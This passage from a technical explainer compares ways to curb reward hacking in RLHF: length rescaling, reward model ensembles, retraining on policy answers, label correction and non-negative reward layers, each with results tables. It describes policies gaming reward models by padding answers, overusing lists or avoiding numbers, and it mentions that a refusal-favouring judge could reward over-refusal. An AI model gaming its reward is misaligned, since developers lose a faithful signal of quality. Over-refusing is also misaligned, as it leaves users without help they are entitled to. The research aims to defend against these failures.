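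The combination also becomes stricter as the policy improves. At $\alpha=0.33$, an output twice the average length needs a reward 25% higher than an average-length one to score higher overall. If the average-length answer has a PAR reward of 0.5, the longer one needs 0.62, which takes about half a point more from the reward model. That difference grows to 1.1 points when the average-length answer has a PAR reward of 0.7, and to 5.1 points at 0.8. Above 0.801, the longer answer can't score higher, because it would need a PAR reward above 1. This may explain why output length in the RLHF runs first rose and then fell. Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as the policy first finding better answers and then making them more efficient.

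In these runs, the team trained Qwen3 policies without reasoning, using Liu and colleagues' 8B Llama-based reward model. Lengths are the average number of tokens per answer.

| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard score | Length | AlpacaEval score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B | GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
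| 8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| 8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| 8B | GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the answer length on Arena-Hard even though the team applied the PAR sigmoid for stability, which confirms that bounding rewards doesn't stop padding. The reward model was also one of the best at resisting elaborate style on fixed test answers, so good results on such a test evidently don't guarantee that a policy won't learn to pad.

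Rescaling removed nearly all of the extra length without lowering either score. For the 4B policy, it turned a loss of 6 points on AlpacaEval into a gain of 4. Arena-Hard scores changed much less, by 0.1 and 2.2 points, so the evidence that rescaling shortens answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves them.

The table compares several methods on mathematics after 800 steps of training with rewards computed by a program, and shows how much the form of the correction matters.

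| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Subtracted penalty, coefficient 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Subtracted penalty, coefficient 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Rescaling | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

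The fixed limits did the most harm on the harder AIME problems, where the policy needed longer outputs. The subtracted penalty, which applies only to correct answers and compares them with the group's average length, left AIME scores intact but caused large losses on the easier problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards shallow reasoning. Rescaling improved both scores here, but on LiveCodeBench a 7B policy trained with it scored 0.8 points lower than with ordinary GRPO, while its output was about a third shorter.

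To choose $\alpha$, the team considered an answer with the highest reward in its group and an average length. If $\alpha$ is too large, even this answer can fall below the group's average after rescaling, and training would discourage it. They measured how often that happened early in training and picked the largest $\alpha$ that avoided it in at least 99.9% of groups. At an $\alpha$ of 1, outputs became much shorter, but the policy improved little in ability. Values below 0.33 made outputs longer without consistent improvement. The right value depends on how widely the shaped rewards vary within a group, so a developer with a different reward model should repeat this calibration.

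### What a larger reward model can take over

Shaping is least needed for limiting extreme scores. A more accurate reward model should produce fewer undeserved outliers, GRPO limits the weight of those that remain, and NVIDIA's 72B run did about as well without tanh as with it. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports this. They trained a 14B policy to repair software and rewarded each repair for its similarity to a programmer's own solution. They measured similarity with either a simple text comparison or a 72B language model, and shaping meant setting every reward below 0.5 to zero.

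| Similarity measure | Repairs solved, no shaping | Repairs solved, with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| 72B model | 42.3% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that low scores from the text comparison were unreliable and worth discarding, while low scores from the 72B model were still informative. This is plausible, but the differences of 0.2 and 0.4 points could easily be chance, because with 500 problems and four attempts at each, the standard error of each figure could be as large as 1.1 points.

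Bounding is still necessary when a developer combines a learned score with another reward, however good the reward model is. In the stage that trained NVIDIA's reasoning-only models to follow exact instructions, a program checked whether each answer met the requirements. With that check alone, the policy became worse at general chat, because a badly written summary, for example, passes if it stays under the word limit. The team therefore gave failed answers 0 and passing answers 1 plus the sigmoid of the 72B model's normalised score. In a group of eight, a passing answer gets between 1.07 and 1.93, so better answers earn more among those that pass. Bounding the score also prevents a well-written answer that breaks an instruction from scoring higher than one that passes.

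To correct for length, the developer needs to know whether the final answers or the reasoning is growing. If the answers grow but their style-corrected rating doesn't improve, the reward model probably favours length, and a larger or better-trained one may be enough to fix this, as NVIDIA's size comparison suggests. If the reasoning grows while the answers stay the same length, a new reward model that also scores only the answers is unlikely to help. The developer then has to decide how much extra reasoning an improvement justifies and add a matching penalty on reasoning length to the reward.

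## What can replace a larger reward model

A team that can't run a 72B reward model can still make a 7B one harder to exploit. It can score each answer with several reward models, retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers, or change how the reward model learns from its labels. These methods correct different errors, so the team should first find out whether its reward model's errors come mainly from noise, bias or unfamiliar answers.

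### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Teams usually train the members on the same preference pairs with different random seeds and average their scores. Averaging reduces noise, but one member with a very large error can still pull the average up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

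$$r_{\text{low}}=\min_i r_i\qquad\qquad r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from member $i$, $\bar r$ is the average of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
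| Good and concise | 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.42 |
| Exploits an error in the third model | 1, 1, 7 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| The good answer, padded to twice its length | 4, 4.5, 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.42 |

The average ranks the exploit above the good answer, while both cautious rules rank the exploit last. All three rules rank the padded answer first because every ensemble member rewards length, and by similar amounts.

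The cautious rules also have drawbacks. A developer has to choose the variance coefficient $\lambda$ again for each reward model, because doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance. Taking the lowest score needs no coefficient, but the lowest score is noisier than the average. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, averaging cuts the noise variance to 20% of a single model's, while taking the lowest score cuts it only to 45%.

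Both rules also need the members to share a zero point. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one member may score every answer 10 points below the others. Its score is then always the lowest, and the ensemble behaves like that one model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. With GRPO, a developer can instead subtract each member's group average from its scores before combining them.

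### Random errors and shared ones

Coste and colleagues used a 7B gold reward model to label answers from a 1.4B policy, then trained five proxy reward models on the same pairs. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. They then used proxies with 44 million parameters to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. The ensembles achieved about 30% more true reward than a single proxy when the labels were correct, and 70 to 75% more when a quarter were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average overoptimised when trained on the flipped labels.

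With PPO, the ensembles still needed a small KL penalty. Without one, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it over 3,000 steps with no noticeable loss of true reward, whereas a single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost a good deal of true reward as a result.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They pre-trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, five times at each size, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models with different pre-training seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

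Ensembles with more varied members chose better summaries. When the 3B models picked the best of several summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pre-training and 90% for one whose members were pre-trained separately. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as the cautious rules. During RLHF, the true reward still fell in some runs, most often with single models and least often with separately pre-trained ensembles.

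The ensembles failed wherever their members had learned the same preference. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After RLHF with a five-member ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move the policy to answers far from the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way and their low disagreement looks like confidence.

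The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model's score as the truth, so any bias toward length in that model counted as real quality. Many of the remaining errors came from random label flips. An ensemble is well suited to such errors, but it probably wouldn't stop the padding that NVIDIA's 7B reward model encouraged.

In a later comparison, the gains from using an ensemble were small and inconsistent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) included an ensemble among its baselines. The ensemble raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points in three comparisons and lowered it by 1.2 points in a fourth.

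### What an ensemble costs

Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, five 7B reward models take about 40 accelerator-hours to score a run's answers, compared with 82 for one 72B model. Training them takes 25 hours instead of 49, and they occupy 70 gigabytes instead of 144.

A KL penalty adds compute that those estimates left out, because the reference model has to process every token the policy writes. For an 8B policy that writes 6,000 tokens per answer, this takes about 55 accelerator-hours. A run with five 7B reward models and a weak penalty then takes about 313 hours, slightly more than the 300 for a plain run with the 72B model. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the ensemble run takes about 85 hours and the 72B run about 118. For a reasoning policy, total compute is therefore about the same, and the reason to choose the ensemble is that it needs less memory.

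*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less computation. A team can put several scoring layers on one shared language model, which takes little more computation than producing a single score. It can also train a small set of extra parameters for each ensemble member (LoRA), which worked better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers. A third option is to average the parameters of several trained models into one, which then takes no more computation to score a response than any one of them.

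All of these save money by starting from the same pre-trained model, but such ensembles were less effective than separately pre-trained ones in the experiments that compared the two. Few teams can pre-train a model five times, but most could build the ensemble from existing models in different families, such as Qwen and Llama. These should differ at least as much as models trained with different pre-training seeds, though a bias in the preference pairs would still affect every member.

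### Retraining on the current policy's answers

New human comparisons can correct errors that an ensemble's members share. The developer pauses RLHF, samples pairs of answers from the current policy, has people label them, and retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs before continuing. If the policy has started to write lists everywhere, annotators see many pairs in which the list is the worse answer.

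Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for true reward, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round covers $d/k$ and gains $\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)$, so all the rounds together gain

$$R_k(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. The table uses the same illustrative coefficients as before, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$.

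| Rounds | True reward at $d=10.3$ | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 9.0 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 6.40 | 17.9 | 7.17 |

Retraining once, halfway through, adds $0.4\times10.3\times\log2=2.86$. This brings the total to 3.55, compared with 3.09 for a single, more robust reward model with $\beta=0.3$ at the same distance. In theory, one retraining can help more than cutting $\beta$ by a quarter.

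The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. With constant coefficients, every round can repeat the first round's gain of 1.79, which is optimistic because a better policy usually has less left to learn. The formula also predicts unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, so Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance. They didn't test the formula with retraining.

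Retraining also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, and random scoring errors mainly affect $\alpha$. It mainly helps with unfamiliar answers. It corrects a bias only if the new labels reveal it, so if annotators like padding, the reward model will learn that preference again.

Some direct evidence supports training the reward model on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained this way ranked the policy's answers more accurately than one trained only on a public dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different reward models' scores for the policy's answers diverged as RLHF continued, particularly with a weak KL penalty. A developer with two or three reward models could use growing divergence as a signal to retrain. The new training pairs should also include answers that all the models score highly, because that is where shared errors would be.

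Labels are the main expense, since retraining a 7B model takes only 5 or 6 accelerator-hours per round. If an annotator needs five minutes per pair, 10,000 new pairs take more than 800 hours of work. A downloaded 72B reward model could label them instead in about 2 accelerator-hours, compared with 82 for scoring every answer in a run. The small model would inherit the large one's biases, and Gao and colleagues still saw overoptimisation with proxies trained on a larger model's labels. But a team that can borrow enough memory for an afternoon can get some of a large model's judgement this way with little compute.

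### Correcting mistaken labels

For teams that already have plenty of feedback but don't trust it, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate how unreliable each of the other labels is. The method is for feedback that marks single answers as good or bad, such as likes.

A small network predicts two error rates for each answer: $\mu$, the chance that a good answer got a bad label, and $\nu$, the chance that a bad answer got a good one. The method uses these rates to estimate the true labels, then trains the network to make the answers and their estimated labels match the checked examples as closely as possible. Similar answers should therefore end up with similar labels.

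The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. If $\ell_1$ is the loss for calling an answer good and $\ell_0$ the loss for calling it bad, an answer with a good label contributes

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With both error rates at 20%, a good label contributes $1.33\,\ell_1-0.33\,\ell_0$ and a bad label contributes $1.33\,\ell_0-0.33\,\ell_1$. A good answer gets the right label 80% of the time, so its average contribution is exactly $\ell_1$, as if every label were correct. When labels are very unreliable, the correction adds a lot of random variation to training, because the weights become large. At error rates of 45%, they grow to 5.5 and −4.5.

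To test the method, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean in each of three public datasets and corrupted the rest. The table gives results for a safety dataset, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model predicts. TrainRef is the strongest of the competing methods that also use clean labels.

| Base model | Ordinary training | TrainRef | CleanRM |
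|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.611 | 0.749 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.670 | 0.766 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.635 | 0.759 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.673 | 0.791 | 0.808 |

The 8B Llama model with corrected labels clearly beat the 70B model with ordinary training. Most of the gain at 8B didn't require clean labels, since SelectiveRM, a competing method that uses none, reached 0.734 at that size. Larger models still did better after the correction. The label noise was artificial, so the gains on real annotators' mistakes may be smaller.

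The team then trained two 8B policies with GRPO. Qwen3 gave safe answers to 79.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when trained with CleanRM, compared with 66.5% with the ordinary reward model. For Llama, the figures were 69.6% and 52.2%. The judge counted refusals as safe, and the team reports no matching test of ordinary helpfulness, so a policy that refused too much could also have scored well. The runs show that better labels produce a better reward early in training. But they lasted only 20 steps and kept a KL coefficient of 0.001, so they can't show whether a small reward model would stay reliable for 800 steps without stabilisers.

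For a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, 5% would be about 4,100 checked labels. On one of the other datasets, the benefit levelled off at around 60% of the clean set. However, NVIDIA's data consists of pairs, a case Pan and colleagues leave to future work. If the checked labels share the annotators' preference for longer responses, the method will treat that preference as correct.

### Restricting what the reward model can use

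Duan and colleagues change the reward model's last layer instead of its data. An ordinary reward model combines thousands of internal features, each with a positive or negative weight. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model computes

$$r=\sum_{k}\theta_k\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge0,\ \Phi_k\ge0$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly an answer shows feature $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that feature for all answers. Training penalises departures from a starting assumption that favours small values, so most features stay near zero. If an answer scores 0.8 on correctness and 3 on length, and the weights are 2 and 0, its reward is 1.6 and its length adds nothing. The model also treats both quantities as uncertain and samples them during training, which discourages it from relying on a precise value of any one feature.

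The method increased the training time of an 8B reward model only slightly, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent for small reward models built on Google's Gemma.

| Base model and data | Ordinary | Ensemble | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 pairs | 75.7 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
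| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 pairs | 77.5 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

For both base models, the new layer trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary layer trained on ten times as many. The method helped less when the reward model was already strong. Applying it to an 8B reward model that scored 93.1 raised the score only to 93.6.

The results on length are mixed. On pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12 for the first Gemma model. But its accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, which is still below chance. The model evidently didn't learn to recognise the better answer by relying less on length.

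The evidence from RLHF is weaker than it first appears. Duan and colleagues trained two 8B policies with PPO and the 8B reward model, and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks. But their averages for the starting policies don't match the individual scores, and recalculating from those scores gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the larger gain. On one of them, a set of trivia questions, the score rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, probably because the policy changed how it formats its answers. For the other policy, four of the five competing methods had a higher average than theirs.

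On ArenaHard, a judge preferred the first trained policy to its starting point in 50% of comparisons, preferred the starting point in 22%, and called the rest ties. Two human experts also favored the trained policy. This shows that training helped, but training with an ordinary reward model might have helped as much.

### Comparing the remedies

No one seems to have compared any of these remedies with a larger reward model at equal compute. In the closest comparison for ensembles, Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble still helped when its members grew to 1.3B parameters, and concluded that ensembling adds to the benefit of larger models. An equal-compute test would compare ten 7B reward models with one 72B model, since both take about 80 accelerator-hours to score a run.

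If a 7B reward model rewards padding, I would first pay for new comparisons, choosing pairs in which the longer answer is worse. An ensemble makes more sense when reward models trained with different seeds disagree widely. The non-negative layer is easy enough to try alongside either, provided it passes the same tests as any other reward model.

The costs below are additions to a run with one 7B reward model and an 8B policy that writes 6,000 tokens per answer.

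| Remedy | Mainly repairs | Main weakness | Added cost | Test against a larger reward model at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B reward model | Unfamiliar answers, some bias | Keeps biases in its data | 74 accelerator-hours per run, 44 for training, 130 GB | Not applicable |
| KL penalty and reward shaping | Limits the damage from all three errors | Leaves the reward model's errors in place; weak against padding | About 55 accelerator-hours per run, plus tuning | None found; NVIDIA's runs used different policies |
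| Ensemble of five 7B models | Noise | Members share biases | 32 accelerator-hours per run, 20 for training, 56 GB | None found |
| Fresh comparisons | Unfamiliar answers, and bias if the labels reveal it | Benefit of repeated rounds is only an estimate | 5 or 6 accelerator-hours per round, plus labels | None found |
| CleanRM | Mistaken labels | Needs checked labels; not yet extended to pairs | A small extra network, plus the checked labels | None found; an 8B model beat an ordinary 70B one at predicting labels |
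| Non-negative reward model | Reliance on length and style | Little gain on a strong 8B model | 1 to 8% more reward model training time | None found |
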